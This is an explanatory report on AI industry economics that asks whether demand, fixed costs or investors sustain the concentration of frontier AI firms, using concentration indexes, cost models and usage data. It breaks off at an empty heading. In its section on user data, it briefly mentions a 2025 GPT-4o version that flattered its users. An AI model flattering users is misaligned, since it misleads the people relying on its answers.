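# Does market demand sustain the concentration of power in frontier AI firms?

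## The AI market and what concentration means in it

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text, including computer code, after training on very large amounts of it. Frontier AI firms are the handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the highest capability available. Their decisions affect what AI costs, who gets the most capable versions and on what terms, and people disagree about why so few firms stay ahead. The reason may be market demand, meaning what consumers and organisations use and pay for at given prices. If so, the leading firms should weaken when customers leave. But a firm can also stay ahead because hardly anyone else can afford to compete, or because investors, suppliers and governments keep it there. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing who sells what to whom, and what a measure of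 concentration does and does not capture.

### From chips to applications

AI reaches its users through several layers of suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) searched some 13,000 public documents for ties between organisations and found about 9,700 organisations in the chain. It describes the chain as a network because money and services also flow in loops, but the main layers still have an order.

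The AI supply chain starts with chips. Nvidia and AMD design the processors, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which three firms supply, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that one firm does close to 90 per cent of the packaging. In 2023, Nvidia held 90 per cent of the market for graphics processing units, the main kind of AI chip, according to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*.

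Cloud companies buy the chips, fill data centres with them and rent out the computing power. The three largest, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, had 74 per cent of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD brief.

Model developers use that computing power to train models. Besides the three frontier firms already named, they include Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Some keep their models closed, so customers can reach them only through the developer or its chosen partners. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 43 developers on the market at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Most newcomers specialised in open-weight models, while the number of closed developers hardly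 changed.

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, is a business of its own. Cloud companies offer it, as do specialists such as Together AI, Cerebras and Groq. Developers decide who may offer their closed models, but nobody decides who may offer an open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 companies serving some open-weight models at once. The number of inference providers in their data rose from 27 to 90 during 2025.

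Aggregators give customers one connection to many models and providers. OpenRouter, the largest, offers hundreds of models and charges a 5.5 per cent fee when customers buy credits. Most people encounter AI through the application layer, which includes chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, coding tools such as Cursor, and AI features in office software.

Many companies work in more than one layer, which economists call vertical integration. Google runs a cloud, trains models and puts them into its own products. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, in which it has invested $8 billion. It also supplies Anthropic as its primary training partner and resells its models.

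### How AI is sold

Businesses that build AI into their own software mostly pay by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. Providers quote prices per million tokens. They charge more for tokens in the answer than for tokens in the customer's request, because the model produces the answer one token at a time but can process the whole request in one pass. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. Providers can cache text that the customer sends repeatedly, such as standing instructions, and charge much less for it.

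For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Summarising a 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens cost 3 cents for reading and 1.5 cents for writing. If the model first wrote 9,000 tokens of reasoning, billed at the writing rate, that added 13.5 cents, three times the 4.5 cents for the text the customer could see.

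With a subscription, a consumer pays a fixed monthly fee, or an employer pays per employee (a "seat"), and within limits the bill does not depend on use. Light users subsidise heavy ones, and a very heavy user can cost the seller more than the fee. ChatGPT and its rivals also have free versions, and some inference providers give away limited access to popular open-weight models. Other customers or investors pay for that computing. Free use is evidence that people like a product at a price of zero, which is weaker evidence of demand than a sale.

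### Measuring concentration

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the market share of firm i in per cent, and the sum runs over all firms in the market. The example in the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) has four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which gives an index of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. Because shares are squared, one large firm adds far more to the index than several small ones with the same combined share. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is a little under four in this example.

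Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated the index for the sale of model inference. It fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 a year later, 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent over the three years, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent in 18 months. The combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95 per cent to 81.

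OpenAI's loss of share accounts for more than all of that fall. Its contribution to the index dropped by 3,069 points, from 65² = 4,225 to 34² = 1,156, while the whole index dropped by only 2,472. The combined contribution of the other firms rose from about 330 points to 930, as the market went from one dominant firm to a group of large ones.

Du had no transaction data and estimated the shares from proxies, and the paper does not explain how it built them. The datasets it lists cover prices, training costs and model characteristics, but not quantities bought. The direction is believable, since OpenAI had few commercial rivals in early 2023, but the exact level is unreliable.

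At 2,086, the 2026 figure makes the market highly concentrated under current US merger guidelines, which set the line at 1,800. Du calls the figure "moderately concentrated" and concludes that the market is correcting itself, so antitrust action is less urgent. That label comes from thresholds that the US agencies adopted in 2010 and have since dropped, under which a market counted as highly concentrated only above 2,500. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued jointly in 2023, restored the 1,800 line that had applied from 1982 until 2010. After the change of administration, the FTC announced in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect, and the Department of Justice told its staff that it would use them "until further notice". Akimitsu still treated 1,800 as the agencies' line in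 August 2026. High concentration is not an offence in itself, since the agencies use the thresholds to screen mergers.

Akimitsu's own figure for the model layer is much lower, as the following comparison shows.

| Market | HHI | Equal-sized firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inference, early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 | Du |
| Model inference, early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 | Du |
| Model usage on OpenRouter | about 1,150 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
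| Cloud | 1,410 | 7.1 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | Akimitsu |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 | Akimitsu |

The two concentration indexes for this layer, 1,150 and 2,086, fall on opposite sides of the legal threshold. Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. OpenRouter's customers are largely software developers who chose a service that makes changing models easy, so their usage is likely to be more spread out than other people's. OpenRouter's data also excludes chats on ChatGPT's own website. Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, whereas Du estimates that OpenAI still had a third of the market a few months later.

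### Revenue, tokens and users

The choice of what to count matters more in AI than in most industries, because prices run from zero to many dollars for the same number of tokens. An invented market of three firms shows the effect, with shares in per cent:

| Firm | Users | Revenue | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free assistant with a paid version | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Expensive model for businesses | 15 | 40 | 30 |
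| Cheap open-weight model | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| HHI | 6,650 | 4,200 | 3,400 |

The firms and their customers are the same in every column, yet the index nearly doubles between tokens and users, and the leader changes.

Anthropic gets about 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses and 20 per cent from consumers, while OpenAI gets 34 per cent from businesses and 66 per cent from consumers, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a study of how AI suppliers might shut out rivals. OpenAI therefore looks larger relative to Anthropic when the market is measured by users than when it is measured by business spending. Total revenue is also hard to compare, because companies can count sales made through other firms differently. The same study notes that an estimate of $30 billion a year for Anthropic in March 2026 includes money that customers paid to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for Anthropic's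 models. A company that counts only its own share of such sales reports less revenue from them.

The measures differ most for open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that these models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models of similar ability, but that their share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed below 30 per cent. If every open token sold at a tenth of the closed price, 30 per cent of the tokens would bring in about 4 per cent of the revenue. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) documents that developers outside the top 20 went from 20 per cent to more than half of all open-model downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But downloads are free, and they don't measure how much a model is used. *State of AI* (2026) reports that two DeepSeek models had over half of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens in late 2024, while no single model had more than a quarter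 a year later. These shares are for models rather than companies, so a company with five popular models is counted as five competitors.

US merger policy allows several measures of market share. The Department of Justice's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration*, another part of the 2023 guidelines, recommends revenue because it is readily available and often reflects what customers find attractive. Unit sales can be a better measure where a cheap product replaces an expensive one, which is a reason to count tokens when open-weight models are replacing closed ones. The number of users is useful where price matters little or not at all, as with free assistants. Where customers sign long contracts or rarely reconsider their supplier, revenue from new customers may be a better guide to the future than total revenue.

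Measured concentration also depends on which models are counted as part of the same market. Demirer and colleagues find that programmers use models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play run mostly on much weaker ones. If a cheap model can't replace a frontier model in programming, the programming market has fewer real sellers than an index for all AI models indicates.

### Market share and power

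Market concentration describes how sales or use are divided among firms. Power is concentrated when a few firms can set terms for others through prices, access, technical capability or political influence. The two often occur together, but either can exist without the other.

A firm can have a large market share but little power if customers would leave as soon as it raised prices. Its power therefore also depends on contestability, which is how easily a rival can enter the market or overtake it. The OECD has evidence of contestability among AI models. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually keeps that position for only a few months. Concentration may also rise because better firms have won. Akimitsu cites this warning from the economist Carl Shapiro, who considers it important to ask why concentration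 rose in each market.

Power without market share is easiest to see further up the supply chain. ASML sells no AI models, but nobody can make leading-edge chips without its machines. Akimitsu argues that the danger with such inputs is that the supplier, or its government, cuts off supply. A higher price does little damage because these inputs are a small part of the final cost. If an input makes up 2 per cent of a product's cost, doubling its price adds 2 per cent to the total.

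Akimitsu concludes from figures like those in the first table that the debate about AI competition has focused on the least concentrated part of the chain. The index supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that frontier AI firms have little power. Calculating the index separately for each layer treats Google's cloud and Google's models as if they had different owners, and it leaves out Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Cen and colleagues map such ties because dependence on a scarce input gives the supplier power over the buyer, whatever their market shares. A developer of a closed model can also decide which companies get its most capable version, and the OECD lists such selective access as a risk to competition. Akimitsu also takes up the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm the means and motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its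 market.

### Three explanations and what they predict

One reason the leaders stay in front may be that customers prefer them. The best evidence in this section is that closed models kept more than 70 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens although comparable open models cost a tenth as much. Those customers were paying extra for reliability, features, reputation or a difference in quality that benchmarks miss.

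Another answer is that high fixed costs limit the market to a few firms. A developer has to pay for computing power, data and scarce experts before it earns anything from a new model, and only a firm with large sales can recover those costs. On this view, customers could end up with four suppliers even if they liked a dozen equally well.

The remaining answer is that investors and suppliers sustain the concentration. Investors cover losses, cloud companies trade computing power for ownership stakes, and chip makers decide whose orders to fill first. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Cen and colleagues also point to circular financing, in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first. Arrangements like these can make a firm look stronger than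 it would on sales to outside customers alone.

Each explanation predicts something different if demand fell by half, or if customers spread themselves more evenly over many suppliers.

| Explanation | Demand falls by half | Customers spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Customers prefer the leaders | Leaders lose income and influence as buyers leave; shares shift only if some firms lose more buyers than others | Concentration falls, and the leaders' hold over prices and terms falls with it |
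| Costs leave room for few | Fewer firms can pay for the next model, some drop out, and concentration rises | Sales per firm become too small, and firms close or merge until few remain |
| Capital and suppliers support the leaders | Firms with strong backers carry on and others fail; the leaders weaken only when the backers withdraw | Sales even out, but the leaders keep their computing power, privileged access and political influence |

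The cost explanation predicts that a shrinking market would become more concentrated. This is the most surprising of the predictions, so the cost explanation is the easiest to test against simple customer preference. It is harder to separate from the role of capital, because weak firms disappear first in both cases. The difference would be whether the survivors have the most sales or the richest backers. Even that could be hard to see over time, because investors put money in expecting future customers. A fall in demand would eventually affect them too, and a firm that seemed independent of its sales for a year might not be after three.

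The record so far is only a partial test of these explanations. If Du's estimates are roughly right, customers spread from one firm to a few between 2023 and 2026, with four still holding 81 per cent. That fits the cost explanation, but it also fits a simple preference for the few models that work best. Demand was also growing quickly. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, whose figures Demirer and colleagues cite, estimated that business spending on metered access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. A market growing that fast can keep preferred firms, low-cost firms and well-financed firms in business at the same time.

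## How demand for better models affects the number of firms

A growing market can support more firms only if the cost of competing grows more slowly than the market. The number of AI developers that customers can sustain therefore depends on how much each one spends before it sells anything and on whether demand for better models pushes all of them to spend more.

### Fixed and variable costs

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a model into three parts. Pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of text, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each use. Inference, which is running the model to produce answers, is a variable cost and is low for each answer. The paper cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's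 Gemini Ultra in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens of output from GPT-4o, a price Korinek and Vipra took to be close to the cost of producing them.

The training cost per answer falls as a model handles more requests, an effect economists call economies of scale. If a model that cost $130 million to train answers a billion requests, the developer has to recover 13 cents of training cost on each answer. With 100 billion requests, the amount falls to about an eighth of a cent. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because the same model can correct prose, plan a holiday, find errors in computer code and answer questions about health. A developer can therefore enter another industry without paying for pre-training again.

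These features have led some economists and lawyers to ask whether AI is a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If F is the cost of training a model and c is the cost of each answer, one firm can supply Q answers for F + cQ. Two firms sharing the same customers spend 2F + cQ, which is F more however large the market gets. But customers may pay enough to cover the training costs of several firms, and competition may be worth more to them than the duplicated training costs.

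In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Minnesota Law Review, 2026), Goldstein and Salib object that high fixed costs alone don't create a natural monopoly. Once a factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. This comparison fits AI badly, because a developer can copy a trained model onto more chips without training it again. Their more important point is that fixed costs matter only relative to the size of the market.

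### How Korinek and Vipra revised their argument

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the market. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. By November 2024, they counted 16 developers with models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare the answers of competing models. OpenAI's best model led Google's by only 37 points, so people would prefer OpenAI's answer about 55 per cent of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra now described competition as "fierce", with prices that barely covered the cost of answering.

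The small gaps among the top four are better evidence that the lead had shrunk than the count of 16 is, because GPT-4 was 20 months old by then and OpenAI's own newest model would have beaten it in about 71 per cent of comparisons.

Korinek and Vipra kept the argument about costs. Spending on computing power for frontier models had grown about threefold a year, so they reasoned that a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers. Better models would also enlarge the market, and they thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster. The journal version, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), still warns of future natural monopolies. So they mainly changed the timing of concentration, which they had described as a feature of the market in 2023 and came to treat as a possible later stage.

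Korinek and Vipra cite the digital platforms of the early 2000s as a precedent. Many firms entered and lost money for years, until the losses drove most of them out and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. They suspect that rising costs had already contributed to several disguised takeovers of AI companies in 2024. In one, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid $650 million for a licence.

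### How many firms a market can support

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for demand to concentrate the market. Suppose that N equal firms share yearly revenue R, and that each keeps a fraction m of its revenue after paying for inference and other variable costs. Each firm then has mR/N left to cover its yearly fixed cost F, so the market can support at most

N = mR/F

firms. With R = $100 billion, m = 0.6 and F = $15 billion, N is 60/15 = 4. Four equal firms have an HHI of 2,500.

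If demand doubles and nothing else changes, the market can support eight firms and the HHI falls to 1,250. But the leading firms may respond to the larger market by spending more on quality. A better model earns twice as much revenue in a market twice the size, so research that was unprofitable may become profitable. Once one firm spends more, its rivals have to match it or lose customers. If this doubles F to $30 billion, the market still supports only four firms.

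The economist John Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost. The cost is sunk because a firm can't recover it by leaving the market, and endogenous because firms choose its size in response to demand and to each other. If each firm's fixed cost always settles at 15 per cent of the whole market's revenue, the market supports N = 0.6/0.15 = 4 firms whether it is worth $100 billion or $1 trillion.

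| Case | Revenue | Margin | Fixed cost per firm | Firms supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100bn | 0.6 | $15bn | 4 |
| Demand doubles, fixed cost unchanged | $200bn | 0.6 | $15bn | 8 |
| Demand doubles, new rivals push margins down | $200bn | 0.45 | $15bn | 6 |
| Demand doubles, fixed cost doubles | $200bn | 0.6 | $30bn | 4 |
| Demand doubles, fixed cost triples | $200bn | 0.6 | $45bn | 2 |
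| Demand halves, fixed cost unchanged | $50bn | 0.6 | $15bn | 2 |
| Demand halves, firms halve their fixed cost | $50bn | 0.6 | $7.5bn | 4 |

Growing demand reduces the number of firms only if fixed costs grow faster than the revenue left to pay for them. For that to happen, customers must be willing to pay for a better model when an adequate one is cheaper, spending must make models noticeably better, and rivals must be unable to get the same improvement cheaply by waiting. If any of these conditions fails, a larger market should have room for at least as many firms.

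The last two rows qualify the prediction that a shrinking market would become more concentrated. The number of survivors need not change if firms can cut research when sales fall, but some will fail if they have already committed the research money. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares this danger to the one railroads faced and warns that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals in a bust.

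Margins also depend on how similar the products are. If models were identical and firms competed only on price, they would undercut one another until the price just covered the cost of inference. Then m would be zero and nobody could recover the cost of training. Several developers can therefore last in a market only if their models differ somewhat, capacity is short, or they refrain from undercutting one another.

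Several theoretical papers reach related results:

- In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a developer trains a model only if the margin on each unit of use, multiplied by use over the model's lifetime, covers the training cost. At a margin of $2 per million tokens, for example, a $1 billion model has to process 500 trillion tokens before a better one replaces it.
- *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares open and closed developers. Fixed costs common to all of them cancel out of the comparison, unless they are large enough to change who takes part. High training costs can thus limit the number of firms without affecting how the remaining ones compete.
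- *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that use human and machine work. A growing market becomes concentrated if returns to scale in machine work are above a threshold. Below it, firms with reasonable unit costs can't grow beyond a certain size, so a larger market needs more of them.

The available numbers don't show whether revenue or fixed cost is growing faster. Training costs that triple every year rise about 1.7-fold in six months. Menlo Ventures' estimate of business spending on metered access rose 2.4-fold in the first half of 2025. On these figures, revenue was growing faster than training costs, so the market could support more firms. But the two growth rates cover different years, and the spending estimate leaves out subscriptions.

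In Du's regression for inference services, a tenfold increase in training cost is associated with a price only about 2.7 times as high. If margins rise in proportion to prices, the developer of the model that cost more to train has to sell about 3.7 times as many tokens to break even. Du interprets this as developers spreading the cost over more users, and considers scale an increasingly important barrier to entry.

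### Whether user data keeps the leaders ahead

Demand could also concentrate the market by improving the leader's product. People who use an assistant provide questions, corrections and ratings. If the developer can train on these, its next model improves and attracts more users, who provide more data. The OECD brief lists such data feedback loops among the risks to competition, citing work by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright.

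The strength of the loop depends on how much additional data helps a firm that already has a lot. Suppose a model gains one point of quality each time its stock of user data doubles. A leader with 800 million conversations would be three points ahead of a follower with 100 million. If each then collected another 100 million, the lead would shrink to about 2.2 points. If the leader collected eight times as much new data because it had eight times as many users, both stocks would grow by the same percentage and the lead would stay at three points. User data alone would widen the lead only if the leader's stock grew by a larger percentage than the follower's, or if the returns to data diminished more slowly than assumed here.

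Korinek and Vipra cite a similar result by the economist Joshua Gans, in which data can favour the firm that is behind if returns to data diminish quickly enough. They also doubt that user data is the main source of better models. Unlike users of a social network, ChatGPT users gain little directly when another person joins.

Goldstein and Salib think the loop has weakened further since the rise of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The scarce inputs are good problems and reliable ways to check the answers, which engineers can build without a large user base. User data can even do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI had trouble with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Goldstein and Salib blame too much training on user preferences.

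They allow for an exception where software can't check the work. To learn an electrician's job, for example, a model might have to direct a person through real repairs and observe the results. A firm with many customers doing such work could have an advantage that rivals can't easily reproduce. But firms might instead pay people to produce the training data, in which case money would matter more than market share. For general models, the evidence for a strong data loop is weak. Users' familiarity with a product may be a more important advantage, but it doesn't require the product to learn from them.

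### Fast followers

The main challenge to the cost argument is that matching last year's best model is much cheaper than building this year's. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons. First, researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. The essay cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. Second, performance follows a power law in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so a rival with far less compute can still come close.

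Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4. In late 2024, about 21 months after its release, DeepSeek reported training a considerably better model for a little over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

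The halving rate helps a patient rival more than a quick one. At one halving every eight months, a $100 million model would cost about $59 million after six months and $16 million after 21. Goldstein and Salib call an equally good model "cheap" six months later, but a saving of about 40 per cent doesn't justify that word. DeepSeek did better than the general trend. To stay six months behind the frontier, a firm also has to keep catching up as the frontier advances, which takes continuing research as well as one well-documented recipe.

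According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. If progress doubles in speed, a firm that is still six months behind the leader is twice as far behind in ability.

How much that gap is worth depends on customers. Most of OpenRouter's usage still goes to closed models despite their much higher prices, so followers can have a substantial share of usage but little of the revenue. Sales gains don't necessarily shrink when benchmark gains do, because a company may pay a great deal for a model that completes a difficult programming task slightly more often, especially if an employee loses an afternoon to each failure.

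Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small relative to the market. They compare OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion with about $5 billion for inference and a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5. The $8 billion left after inference would pay for training eight such models. But they acknowledge that frontier firms run at a loss, which they attribute mainly to spending on research, development and growth. If a firm can stop that spending and keep its customers, $1 billion is a fair measure of F. If it would lose them within a year, most of the spending belongs in F, and the market would support far fewer than eight firms. Whether firms can stop this spending without losing customers is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides, although neither puts it in these terms.

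The OECD data supports part of the fast-follower argument. The number of developers on its frontier, which consists of the best model available at each price, has risen from two to eight. In January 2024, nine developers offered language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks, and by April 2026 there were 47. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent between those two dates, which is equivalent to prices halving about once a year.

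A natural monopoly with no effective rivals would probably not look like this. But it is unclear how much of the fall in prices is due to rivalry, because a monopolist whose costs fell would usually cut its prices too. The eight developers also don't all compete for the same customers. A cheap, mediocre model can be on this frontier if no better model sells at its price. The data is therefore good evidence that firms can enter at some level of quality, but not that eight can afford to build the most capable model. The OECD describes the market as highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow.

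Spending can also rise when prices fall. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many intermediate steps, use far more tokens than a chat. If the price of a token falls by 80 per cent and a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before. This could raise R, but whether the market could then support more firms again depends on what happens to F.

### Training compute and the full cost of a model

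In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a frontier model then cost about $100 million to train and that the cost would reach $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites this forecast and considers it refuted that such costs give the leading firms an advantage. New figures from Anthropic bear on this dispute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning.

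Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) adds that outside estimates had been too high and that algorithms had improved faster than compute had grown. If a rented chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, far below Amodei's forecast.

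The disclosure covers most of the year's models but not necessarily the largest. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), points out that the figures are consistent with Anthropic's biggest models having used more.

Cheap training runs should help entrants if the methods behind them spread, but labs keep many of their methods secret. Epoch AI uses the term software efficiency for reaching the same capability with less compute. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If McCandlish is right, a rival would have to spend more than $140 million to produce the same model, and a lack of knowledge would hold it back as much as a lack of capital.

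A final training run is also only part of the cost of competing. Developers test many ideas that fail, and those experiments need chips and researchers too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where the labour can come from people or from AI. With the same labour, ten times as much research compute yields about 2.8 times as much progress. The returns diminish, but a firm with much more compute still moves ahead faster. The exponents are assumptions of the model, so the factor of 2.8 is only illustrative.

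Kaplan's figures also suggest that firms can compete on quality without ever-larger pre-training runs. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains, but it takes engineers, well-designed problems and compute. An endogenous sunk cost can therefore grow even when spending on pre-training, its most visible part, does not.

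The disclosure therefore weakens the claim that the price of one enormous training run excludes all but the richest firms. It provides little information about F, which has to include all the research a firm needs to keep its position. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research.

### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) builds four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether AI models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. These correspond roughly to m and F, because interchangeable products have thin margins and high capital requirements mean a high fixed cost. The following table adds invented values for m and F, with revenue of $100 billion in each scenario.

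| Scenario | Models | Capital needed | Who gains | m | F | mR/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable | Low | Application developers and distributors | 0.2 | $2bn | 10 |
| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable | High | Owners of infrastructure | 0.2 | $15bn | 1.3 |
| Specialized Frontiers | Different in each field | Low | Firms with proprietary data and industry ties | 0.6 | $2bn | 30 |
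| Big AI | Different in quality | High | Frontier AI firms and large technology companies | 0.6 | $15bn | 4 |

Brent Crude AI, named after a grade of oil, has room for the fewest firms. Gahntz expects its companies to be on the scale of Exxon. At a margin of 20 per cent, hardly more than one developer could recover $15 billion. As firms left, the survivors could raise prices, and three could stay in business if margins rose to 45 per cent. Customers who treat models as interchangeable might therefore end up with less choice than customers who care about the differences. Specialized Frontiers has room for 30 firms in total, but a hospital or a law firm might have only one or two good suppliers in its own field.

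The premium that customers pay for closed models fits the Big AI scenario, while the rapid spread of models a year or so behind the frontier looks more like Generic AI. Both could persist if only some work needs the best model. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify frontier firms' valuations, which gives their investors a reason to keep financing the race. Suppliers of chips and computing power gain in all four scenarios, so even a market with 30 developers could depend on one company for its processors.

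## How businesses choose and switch AI models

How far a developer can raise its price above the cost of inference depends on whether its customers would accept another model instead. Purchasing records are better evidence of this than benchmarks, because a business may stay with a model that scores worse than a cheaper rival. But the records seem to conflict. The most popular model changes every few months, yet most businesses do nearly all their work with one model.

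### The purchasing records

The most detailed records come from Demirer and colleagues, who combined two sources. They collected each model's price and daily token count from OpenRouter's public pages, with a complete series from January 2025, and a breakdown of sampled requests by type of work. They also obtained individual firms' daily usage on Azure between July 2023 and June 2025 from Microsoft. They compared models' abilities using the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from eight benchmarks.

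Neither source represents the whole market. OpenRouter carries nearly every model, but many of its customers are start-ups, and programming makes up almost half of their recent usage. Azure probably has more established companies among its customers, but OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones there in those years. OpenRouter was also small. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study by one of the same economists, estimated its sales at just over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or roughly $73 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of what Menlo Ventures estimated businesses were spending on metered access by the middle of that year. OpenRouter has since grown rapidly. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the investment firm's report on business spending, agents alone now use 131 trillion tokens a week through OpenRouter. All its customers used more than 100 trillion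 in the whole of 2025.

Demirer and colleagues use only the OpenRouter data in the version published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, and its abstract no longer lists multihoming or price sensitivity among the findings. Those two results need more caution than the ones about prices and turnover.

### Turnover without much switching

The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of the platform's tokens. The same ten had about 30 per cent in September, and none of them existed in February. Developers' shares also shifted. Anthropic had half of all tokens early in the year, Google passed 40 per cent around mid-year, and DeepSeek peaked at 20 per cent. xAI released a cheap programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, at the end of August and soon had a large share.

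Little of this seems to have come from customers leaving one developer for another. Demirer and colleagues plotted the use of competing models for 20 days before and after several releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as the new model gained, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely fell. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released a few weeks earlier, had mostly added to total use. Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in the programming tool Roo Code, gained its share within a week, while use of Claude 4 Sonnet stayed on its previous trend.

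A developer's share can therefore fall sharply even if no customers leave. If Anthropic handles 50 of every 100 tokens and xAI then brings in 40 new ones, Anthropic's share drops from 50 to 36 per cent. A slow drift from one developer to another would not show up in the method's 20 days of data. Still, the results suggest that turnover is weaker evidence of contestability than it looks. An entrant can find customers within weeks, which is important, but most of its usage may come from new customers or new work.

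In spring 2025, developers on OpenRouter used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which puzzled Fradkin because Gemini was cheaper and scored higher on a programming benchmark called Aider. Claude cost $3 per million tokens read and scored 60 per cent, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 73 per cent. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that the benchmark missed, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools. If developers chose Claude for its quality, a rival could win them over by building a better model, but customers whose tools fit only one supplier might not notice a better model. Google also limited how much developers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro at first, which may explain part of the gap.

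### Models for different kinds of work

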